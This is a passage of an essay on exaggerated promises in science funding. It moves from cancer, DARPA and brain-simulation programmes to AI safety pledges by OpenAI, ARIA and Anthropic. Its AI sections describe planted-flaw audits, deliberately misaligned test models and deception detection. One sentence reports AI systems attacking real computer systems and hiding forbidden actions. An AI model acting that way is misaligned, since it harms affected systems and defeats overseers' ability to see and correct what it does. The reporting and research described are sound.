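Pipa and colleagues reviewed the project favourably, calling its results "impressive". The Commission appointed all five reviewers, who had taken part in its earlier reviews of the project and interviewed mainly people who had worked on it, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise. They found that few hospitals and researchers used the medical data platform, that the work on brain-inspired AI was fragmented, and that the partners had only partly connected the robotics with the brain models. They admitted that the EBRAINS figures might include people who had logged in only once. They considered the work of linking cells to behaviour still "in its early phase", although this was the main purpose of Markram's simulation.

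Outsiders and former members were harsher. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. Frégnac, who stayed, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Even Pipa and colleagues concede that the early quarrel still partly divides the field.

### Later European flagships

After the quarrel, the Commission launched a third flagship in 2018, on quantum technology, again with an expected budget of €1 billion. It began as a set of separate projects chosen through open competition, which avoided giving a single scientist the kind of control Markram had. Officials already had a good example to copy in the graphene flagship, which was less centralised and had caused little controversy.

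In 2019 the Commission dropped its plans for further flagships, although it had already begun paying six teams to prepare proposals. The Human Brain Project's troubles may have made that decision easier. But the Commission was then reorganising its whole research budget around broader "missions" and partnerships, which is enough to explain the change.

The Commission also kept funding EBRAINS, which the project had built. It rejected a €38 million application in March 2023, but reopened the competition three months later and awarded the full amount in January 2024.

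## Why exaggerated promises win money and who pays for them

Supporters of each programme made several promises. The table lists a prominent one from each.

| Programme | Promise | Who made it | Due | Result | Loss of money, authority or trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War on Cancer | A cure | Mary Lasker's campaigners, then Congress | 1976 | The death rate was still rising in 1976 | None clearly caused by the missed date |
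| Strategic Computing | A robot scout vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle manager | DARPA, with dates from computer scientists | By about 1993 | A useful naval planning tool, but no working vehicle or assistant | DARPA cut AI funding from 1987, and the official responsible said the technology had disappointed |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | An end to at least one type of cancer | Richard Smalley | About 2019 | Better drugs, but the disease still killed about 20,000 Americans that year | None found for this promise |
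| BRAIN Initiative | New research tools, leading to treatments and perhaps cures | President Obama | No date | Many of the tools, early trials and no cures | None clearly caused by the promise |
| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain | Henry Markram | 2019 | Not achieved | Markram lost control, and official mediators reported a "loss of scientific credibility" |

Programmes that missed their goals rarely lost their funding. Congress more than tripled cancer funding between 1971 and 1976, and the European Commission paid for the Human Brain Project for its full ten years. DARPA's AI researchers did lose funding, but Jack Schwartz, who made the cuts, was already a sceptic when he took the job and might have made them anyway.

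The people who made a promise often didn't have to answer for it. Lasker never ran a cancer laboratory, so critics in the 1970s attacked the National Cancer Institute. Robert Cooper had left DARPA by the time Schwartz arrived, and the cuts affected AI researchers, including some in computer vision who had told DARPA that its dates were too optimistic. Markram was unusual because he made the forecast, ran the project and needed the cooperation of the scientists who objected to it.

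These five cases can't show how often exaggeration works, because all five programmes won their money. A fair test would include campaigns that promised a great deal and got nothing, and modest campaigns that succeeded.

### One group's gain and a whole field's loss

An invented example shows why scientists might exaggerate even if it harms their field. Suppose a field has 50 research groups, and one wins an extra $1 million by exaggerating. Some years later the claim fails, funders lose confidence, and the field loses $10 million, or $0.2 million for each group.

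| Situation | Gain | Share of losses | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group exaggerates: that group | $1 million | $0.2 million | +$0.8 million |
| One group exaggerates: each of the others | $0 | $0.2 million | −$0.2 million |
| All 50 exaggerate: each group | $1 million | $10 million | −$9 million |
| 49 exaggerate: the one honest group | $0 | $9.8 million | −$9.8 million |

A group that exaggerates ends up $0.8 million better off than if it had been honest, whatever the others do. But if all 50 groups exaggerate, each loses $9 million. The honest group in the last row does worst, so even a scientist who foresees the damage has a reason to exaggerate.

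Whether a group gains from exaggerating depends on the size of the field. With only five groups, each would bear $2 million of the loss from its own exaggeration, which is more than it gained. With ten groups, each would break even.

Timing makes the temptation stronger. Lenardic, Seales and Covington (2022), in *Hype, skin in the game, and the stability of cooperative science*, point out that publicity brings citations, grants and promotions within months or a few years, while refuting the claim may take decades. They measure a scientist's "skin in the game" by dividing the potential loss by the gain, then multiplying the result by the time from starting the work to publicising it, divided by the time from starting the work to when anyone could check it. If the group in the example publicised its work two years after starting and nobody could check it until twenty years after starting, its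 score would be 0.2 × 2/20, or 0.02, compared with a score of 1 when risk and reward are balanced. They expect more hype in fields such as astrobiology, where checking a claim may require a new space mission, than in engineering, where a bad design soon fails. Their argument is theoretical, and they didn't measure hype across fields.

The example's biggest assumption is that the $10 million loss always happens, whereas the five programmes suggest that funders often forgive or forget. If the loss followed only one exaggeration in ten, the expected cost to each group when everyone exaggerated would be $1 million, and the field would break even. The example also treats the $1 million gain as fixed, but once every applicant promises a revolution, reviewers will presumably discount the word, and scientists will have to exaggerate just to keep up.

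The example also ignores any discoveries the extra money funds. It assumes that the loss stays inside the field, though the promise of a cancer cure may have hurt general biology in the 1970s. The example also treats exaggeration as a calculated choice, but many people who exaggerate believe what they are saying.

### Promotional language in grant proposals

Most of the statistical evidence comes from ordinary grant proposals, which are numerous enough to count. Expert reviewers judge these proposals, so the results may not apply to a legislature considering a national programme.

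Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 summaries of projects that NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed and read samples of each in context. An adjective counted as promotional if they could delete it, or replace it with a neutral word, without changing the information in the sentence. They found 139, including "novel", "critical" and "transformative"; 130 had become more common and 9 less common. The share of summaries with at least one of the 139 rose from 72% to 97%.

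Millar and colleagues report a mean increase of 1,378%, but they averaged the percentage increases of individual words, so words that were once very rare dominate the figure. "Sustainable" appeared once in 1985 and then rose by about 25,000%. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly describes the figure as growth in the total number of promotional words. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, correctly reports that the total roughly doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. Even a doubling may slightly overstate the growth in all promotional language, because the word list leaves out promotional adjectives whose frequency didn't change.

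A promotional word is not necessarily an overpromise, since a method described as novel may well be novel. NIH also asks reviewers to score "innovation" and "significance", so applicants have good reason to mention them. According to Asian Scientist's *How Scientists Are ‘Hyping’ Their Research Proposals*, the researchers later found a similar trend in NIH's own calls for proposals.

Millar and colleagues had no data on rejected applications, so they couldn't tell whether promotional language helped. Peng and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful applications, using 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from one American university to NIH and the National Science Foundation. After adjusting for the applicant's publications, past grants and other factors, they estimated that the chance of success for the Danish applications rose from 11% to 21% between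 the lowest and highest levels of promotional language.

That range overstates the effect for a typical applicant. Qiu and colleagues studied 11,535 biomedical applications and found that promotional words made up 0.93% of the text in funded NIH proposals and 0.89% in rejected ones, a difference of about three words in a proposal of average length. They estimated that the odds of funding were about 1.5 times as high for each extra percentage point of promotional words, but these words make up about 1% of a typical proposal, so adding a point means using about twice as many.

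Neither article shows that promotional language caused the success, since good applicants may write more confidently. Brian Uzzi, who worked on both, argues in Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024) that such language matters for "actually conveying the merits of good ideas". In support of this, Peng and colleagues found more promotional language in proposals that combined earlier research in unusual ways. But these proposals were no more likely to win money, so that kind of originality doesn't explain why the promotional ones did better.

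Experiments would better show whether hype wins money, but the evidence from them is thin. Millar and Budgell's earlier pilot study, mentioned in *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, suggested that hype might bias clinicians but was too small to be reliable. In a newer trial, they added six promotional phrases to summaries of research on spinal care and asked chiropractic students to rate either the original or the altered version. After 36 students had taken part, the phrases had made no significant difference. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, and the students weren't deciding who should get money. Hype may also fail to attract journalists. An earlier study of British university press releases, described in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found that exaggerated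 releases were no more likely to produce news stories.

Word counts will be harder to interpret now that many applicants write with language models, because a rise in words like "crucial" may come partly from the software. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) compares proposals with low and high AI involvement from two American universities. Proposals with high involvement were about four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding, but AI involvement showed no clear link to the National Science Foundation's decisions.

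Interviews show better than word counts whether applicants believe what they write. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed senior academics at two elite universities, one British and one Australian, about the statements of future benefit that funders in both countries required. They summarised the results in *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, an article in The Conversation. Many interviewees thought applicants would almost inevitably inflate these statements when the benefit wasn't obvious. One British professor said of such claims, "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

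This is good evidence that some academics knowingly exaggerate and feel that funders push them into it. It can't show how many do, because the sample was small and nobody checked the statements against what the research later achieved. *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, Chubb's thesis on the same subject, draws on only 51 interviews.

### Do failed claims reduce trust?

Scientists often assume that exaggerated promises damage trust. Most of the quantum physicists interviewed for *Hype in Science Communication* (2023) mentioned harmful effects of hype, such as lost funding after unmet promises. *Below the Surface* (2026) calls the cumulative effect of unfulfilled promises "corrosive". These are informed opinions rather than measurements of trust.

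The most relevant experiments are about vaccines. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government announcement about a new Covid-19 vaccine. Half read a confident version, which said the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The rest read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" bring infections down. Both groups then learned that the best research put effectiveness nearer 40%.

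Both groups trusted the official equally at first, and both lost trust after the correction. But the group that had heard the confident version lost more, and ended up about a third of a standard deviation less trusting than the other group, a fairly small difference. Admitting uncertainty seems to have reduced the loss of trust even though the cautious official was also wrong, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%.

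Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found the same pattern in an experiment with 800 people. In the experiment, a health authority said a vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and then new data showed a link. Trust fell less if the authority had mentioned uncertainty in its first statement.

Admitting uncertainty usually does little to reduce trust at the start. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the 28 had null results. The effect on support for a policy may be different. In five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Kreps and Kriner (2020) found that playing down the uncertainty of Covid-19 projections could raise support in the short term, though later reversals might weaken that support or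 reduce trust in science. A politician who needs a vote next month could reasonably care more about the short-term gain in support.

Exaggeration seems to do little harm to scientists before anything has failed. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans watched news videos about AI with different amounts of hype, which had only limited direct effects on how credible they found scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious gave lower ratings. Impressive science may even raise trust. In *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier report that impressive findings improved people's opinion of scientists in two experiments with 696 British participants, and argue that this lasts after people forget the findings themselves. If that holds for promises too, a bold claim could improve a field's reputation long after people have forgotten when it was supposed to come true.

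None of these experiments reproduces what happened to the five programmes. Participants in the vaccine studies read a claim and its correction in one sitting. To lose trust in scientists over the 1969 cancer advertisement, a voter who read it would have had to remember it for seven years, notice that 1976 had passed, and blame scientists instead of Lasker or Congress. The experiments show that a failed confident claim can reduce trust when someone draws attention to it, which is presumably why articles like Bailar and Smith's worried cancer officials.

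### The case for bold promises

A cautious estimate can also do harm by discouraging worthwhile research. Research often needs many people to commit at once. A young scientist is more likely to enter a field if funders and other scientists seem likely to stay in it, and an ambitious public goal is one way to persuade them all to commit.

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies and their suppliers came to plan around the doubling, which helped make it happen. But Moore's forecast extended an existing trend, and engineers had a good idea of what to try next. In 1971 nobody knew how to cure most cancers, and shared confidence could not have produced the missing biological knowledge by 1976.

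After studying 11 large projects, mostly in poor countries, the economist Albert Hirschman suggested in *Development Projects Observed* (1967) that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. If they saw only the difficulties, he argued, they would never begin. In his account, a "hiding hand" keeps the difficulties out of sight until it is too late to give up, and then people find a way through.

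*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) describes two techniques that, according to Hirschman, lead planners to overlook difficulties. One is to present a project as a simple copy of something that has worked elsewhere. The other is to present it as a complete programme for which experts already have the answers. The campaigners of 1971 used the first when they compared a cancer cure with the moon landing. Hirschman saw these techniques as crutches that planners should throw away as they gained experience, but cancer officials were still setting wildly optimistic dates in 2003.

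Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, thinks Hirschman's lucky escapes are real but uncommon. He and Sunstein assembled data on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries and compared the forecast construction costs and first-year benefits with the actual ones. If Hirschman was right, the benefits should usually have exceeded the forecasts by enough to make up for the extra costs. Flyvbjerg (2018) says in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, a later reply to critics, that this happened in only one project in five. One of Hirschman's favourite successes, a paper mill in Pakistan, later became what Lavagnon Ika, one of those critics, calls "a disastrous development failure".

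Ika had reached the opposite conclusion. He asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects they remembered, and found Hirschman's pattern four times as common as the combination of high costs and disappointing benefits. Flyvbjerg objected that people remember their own projects too favorably and that Ika had counted four of the seven points on his scale as success. Both objections are fair, and measured costs are better evidence than supervisors' recollections.

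Flyvbjerg also suspects that some of the planners' errors are deliberate, because projects compete for limited budgets and promoters therefore have a reason to understate costs and overstate benefits. He and Sunstein admit that there is no sharp line between deliberate misstatement and wishful thinking, and that the people involved may not know which they are doing. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg cites Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, as unusually candid in arguing that low estimates are justified because nothing would get built without them.

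The main weakness in using Hirschman to excuse an overpromise is that his planners didn't know about the difficulties. A promoter who knows about them and conceals them makes someone else take a risk without realising it. Sidney Farber, who seems to have believed that a cancer cure was close, fits Hirschman's account quite well. Cooper doesn't, because he warned Congress about Japanese computers while privately thinking Japan was far behind.

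Hirschman's argument may still fit research better than it fits bridges and dams. A new bridge shows most of its value early, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found that projects with disappointing first-year benefits usually disappointed later as well. Research can prove useful decades later in ways nobody planned, as neural networks did after Strategic Computing. But without a large dataset of research programmes like the one for infrastructure, supporters can always cite the successes and leave out the failures, which is the mistake Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suspect Hirschman made with his 11 cases.

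### Ways out of a failed promise

Leaders of the five programmes rarely had to announce that they had failed. They usually changed something first.

When DARPA folded Strategic Computing into its high-performance computing programme, it changed both the name and the goal. This was probably the most evasive way to abandon the old targets, because no one had to report on them.

Changing the measure of success is harder to judge, because it can hide a failure but the new measure is sometimes better. Flyvbjerg cites the 2012 London Olympics, whose organisers raised the budget partway through and then spent slightly less than the new figure, which made a large overrun look like a small saving. Cancer officials did something similar when they judged past progress by survival rates, which can rise even if no fewer people die. But age-adjusted mortality is a much clearer test of progress than "conquering"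 cancer. An official can make the switch honestly by publishing the results on both measures.

The BRAIN Initiative and the Human Brain Project both ended up with smaller goals. The American planners of the BRAIN Initiative chose theirs early, when Congress could still have objected. Europe's Human Brain Project reduced its goals only under threat of a boycott, after the larger goal had already helped it win the funding competition.

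Postponing a deadline is easy to spot if anyone remembers the first date, because the original goal stays in view. Senator Susan Collins openly acknowledged the missed date when she asked to extend the national Alzheimer's plan by ten years. The National Cancer Institute, by contrast, moved its date from 2000 to 2015 and made the goal more ambitious.

Collins's approach may be less risky than it looks. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public finds researchers more trustworthy when they criticise their own work and say they intend to improve. But it also describes an earlier study in which people trusted psychology less after reading about its planned reforms, possibly because they were surprised to learn that psychologists weren't already working that way.

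## Solutions promised by AI safety researchers and laboratories

Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The companies that build the most capable systems pay for much of this research by hiring researchers and giving them computing power. Philanthropists and a few governments pay for most of the rest. So people who make promises in this field usually want to persuade donors, investors or talented engineers, and they rarely need Congress to vote for funding.

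### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Their goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023), which would be by July 2027.

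Developers align chatbots partly by asking people to judge their answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a huge amount of computing power to work out how to align more powerful systems. The researchers first had to be able to trust it, so they intended to use other AI systems to help evaluate its work and search for dangerous behaviour. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to find out whether their tests detected the misalignment.

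Sutskever and Leike set four years as a target and were "optimistic" about meeting it, but they warned that they might not succeed and admitted that OpenAI had no solution yet. They defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and AI safety. Sidney Farber's 1969 claim that a cancer cure was close had no such qualifications. Four years was still ambitious for a problem nobody knew how to solve, but the announcement was at most a mild overpromise about the science.

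OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Read literally, this covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but some readers thought it also covered whatever the company acquired during the four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and bought another 900 in that period, the literal promise would be 20 units, or 2% of the total, rather than 200.

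Even so, 20% was a large commitment and a good recruiting pitch. Sutskever and Leike told machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" In December 2023 OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. That month the team published its best-known experiment, a useful start on the problem of how people can supervise machines smarter than themselves. A weak AI model supplied the training answers for a much stronger one. The stronger model outperformed the weak one, but usually fell short of what it could do when trained on correct answers.

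In May 2024, ten months after the team was formed, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI could argue that it hadn't technically broken its promise, because it had pledged the computing power to aligning superintelligence, not solely to this team, and had given itself four years. Only the company's internal records could show how much computing power it has used for this work since. But researchers who joined because of the pledge had good reason to feel misled.

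OpenAI lost some of its best-known safety researchers, and the pledge was probably one reason among several. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sutskever had helped remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November, though Altman returned within days. Investors seemed not to mind, since they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI that October. Leike and Sutskever, who had set the four-year goal, also did well. Leike went to lead similar work at Anthropic, a rival company, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months.

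### Mathematical guarantees at ARIA

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, put £59 million into a programme to develop "quantitative safety guarantees", according to its *Safeguarded AI*. A test can show that an AI system behaved well a million times, but not that it will behave well the next time. ARIA hoped to get closer to certainty through mathematical proof.

An electricity grid shows how this would work:

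1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They specify how much risk they will accept, for example a maximum probability that the controller causes a blackout.
3. An AI system designs a controller and produces a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A simpler program that people trust checks the proof, and nobody uses the controller unless it passes.

The method relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. ARIA called this kind of arrangement a "gatekeeper". The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that the method worked in industry and so build agreement that powerful AI should only be deployed this way.

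The main objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the world. If the engineers forget that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, a controller can pass the check and still cause a blackout. A general-purpose chatbot is far harder to model, because nobody has an equation for what a person will do after reading its advice. Supporters can reply that engineers already trust models of bridges and aircraft, and that a formal model at least lets other people inspect its assumptions. This is a good answer for power grids but a poor one for chatbots. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she wrote as programme director in May 2026, Nora Ammann accepts part of the objection, writing that trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She also concedes that an exact proof about a neural network running a power grid may not be achievable,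 and hopes that AI systems can learn to produce other evidence that is easy to check.

By then the programme had already changed direction. ARIA had planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's money, to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning for AI systems with what its call for proposals described as "verifiable safety guarantees". It cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon develop many of the needed abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen no winner.

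ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools that help AI systems write software and prove that it is correct. Dalrymple suggested starting with a firewall for the internet connections that control power and water systems. Faster AI progress was one reason for the change. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

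Verified firewalls would be valuable, but they wouldn't guarantee the safety of the AI system that wrote them. ARIA has therefore given up a large part of its original ambition, at least for now. It did so openly, two years before the programme is due to end. The planners of the BRAIN Initiative also reduced their goals early. ARIA had presented its original promise as a target. The programme kept its money, and the only obvious losers were the teams that had spent months preparing applications.

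### Looking inside the model by 2027

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on the field.

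He could point to some real progress. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers had found that sparse autoencoders could pick out combinations of neurons that each represented one recognisable idea, known as a feature. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. It had also traced how features combine. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

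Anthropic also ran a test closer to the 2027 goal. One team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew the model had a flaw, and a developer checking a new model would not know that.

Amodei was less confident than the 2027 date suggests, which was a target for a somewhat easier task. In his forecast, from the same essay, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He set the earlier date because he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and he didn't want anyone to deploy them without understanding them better.

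Other specialists were already doubtful. In March 2025, a month before the essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests, and gave them lower priority. Some researchers in the field also doubted that interpretability would ever be reliable enough to rule out deception. Amodei himself estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features were perhaps 3% of the total, and a search that found no deceit among them could have missed it in the rest. Most of the doubters thought interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several, but objected to relying on it. In December 2025 the DeepMind team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards more practical problems.

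Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less.

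Anthropic could still be pursuing the 2027 goal despite this change, because detecting most of a model's problems doesn't require fully understanding the model, just as a doctor can detect most illnesses without fully understanding the body. But the goal still seems some way off. Jack Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate cases in which AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. If interpretability already detected most problems reliably, researchers would need to do fewer of these investigations after the fact. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, since nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can measure how many planted flaws they find, but natural ones may be harder to spot.

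### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safeguards it would have to adopt as its models became more dangerous. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

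Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was no longer enough to show that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high.
- Governments had not acted as it had hoped, and US politics had turned against regulation.
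- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND report had found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

An executive put it more simply, telling *Time*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The third reason is a strange argument for dropping a promise to pause. A company makes that promise in case the safeguards aren't ready, and if they are impossible, the reason to pause is stronger. The executive argues more convincingly that if the most careful company stops and its rivals continue, less careful developers will build the most powerful systems. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a useful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each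 other.

But competition was just as easy to foresee in 2023. Anthropic now says it recognised at the time that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time these were needed. Its commitment therefore depended on a political forecast that turned out to be wrong. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic warned that it might change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did too little to correct them.

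It is harder to say what Anthropic gained from its pause commitment. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another, but he doesn't say how many had that commitment in mind.

### Did dropping it cost Anthropic anything?

The backlash began at once. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, which could be the start of damage to the laboratories' shared reputation. Others had never trusted Anthropic much. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

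The largest protest came nine months later, on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

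"Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced and explained the February change in public. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that besides criticising this change, the organisers accused Anthropic of warning about AI systems building better AI systems while presenting this to investors as an advantage, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI development and is unlikely to have objected to Anthropic dropping a commitment to pause. The number of signatories therefore can't measure how much trust Anthropic lost by breaking that commitment.

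The evidence of lost trust is better among Anthropic's former allies. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that some prominent AI safety researchers had openly broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety in September spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters. But the protesters were demanding a ban on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's pursuit of such AI seems to have angered its former allies more than the lack of a pause.

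Investors showed no sign of punishing Anthropic for its February decision to drop the commitment. It raised $81.3 billion in the share sale and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The sale was the largest in history. On the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion. Its value then fell towards $1 trillion in a single week, but the dropped commitment is unlikely to explain the fall because investors had known about it for nine months.

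The dropped commitment caused a clear backlash and probably lost Anthropic some trust among AI safety researchers, but no one can trace any financial loss to it. The loss of trust could still matter because Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from this community.

At the stock exchange, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. This promise is broader than the old commitment and much harder to check, because it sets no threshold. Eleven days later, he delayed Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said he might extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Legal experts had told NPR that shareholders might resist this kind of decision, but the shares rose about 7% that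 morning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is thin evidence, but it suggests that delaying a model need not frighten investors.

Anthropic's other replacement for the old commitments is easier to check. It now publishes dated safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and keeps an archive of those it has met or changed. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of matching the outside hackers it pays to get past its protections against chemical and biological misuse. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, and it reported success in October 2026. It also moved the first deadline for some speculative security research from May to September, explaining that it needed the resources for another goal. None of the five earlier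 programmes attached a level of confidence to its best-known promise. But Anthropic grades its own work and faces no penalty for missing a goal.

### An institute that admitted failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, began working on alignment long before most companies took an interest. In 2017 it started a new line of research that it hoped would make advanced AI systems easier to understand and align. It kept most of the details private, but in 2018 it described the general idea and appealed for engineers to join. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

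Donors kept supporting the institute after the admission. In May 2021, five months later, it announced the largest donation in its history, about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous supporter. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave another $4.4 million. Cryptocurrency prices were close to a record at the time, and the anonymous donor had supported the institute for years, so the admission may have had little to do with either gift. But it didn't ruin the institute, which later put most of its effort into warning the public and governments about AI.

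Other organisations may not be able to admit failure as safely. The institute had argued for years that alignment was extremely difficult, so when its own plan failed, donors who agreed had one more reason to think it was right. The National Cancer Institute could not have explained a missed cure to Congress this way. The alignment institute also depended on a small number of donors who followed its work closely and were therefore more likely to value candour than people who had only read a headline. Nate Soares, who ran the institute when it made the admission, is now its president and signed the November statement against Anthropic.

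### What funders now ask for

Newer funders of alignment research don't necessarily promise a solution, though the two examples here are too few to establish a trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the Alignment Project to pay for work outside the big companies. When OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, it described the purpose as independent research and said no single organisation could ensure that highly capable AI was safe. It promised no breakthrough and gave no date. ARIA's cancelled call was bolder, but it too was worded as an aim.

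Researchers can more easily make modest promises when they seek funding on the grounds that nobody has a solution. OpenAI also argued in 2023 that nobody had one, and it introduced its four-year goal with a warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

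## Dated warnings about AI and their effect on credibility

A warning can be as wrong as a promise, but the error is harder to catch. If a promised cure hasn't arrived by its date, the promise has failed. People who warn of a disaster may think it unlikely and speak up because it would be so bad, so its absence doesn't necessarily show they were wrong. Similarly, most people who insure a house against fire never have one, but that doesn't make the insurance a mistake.

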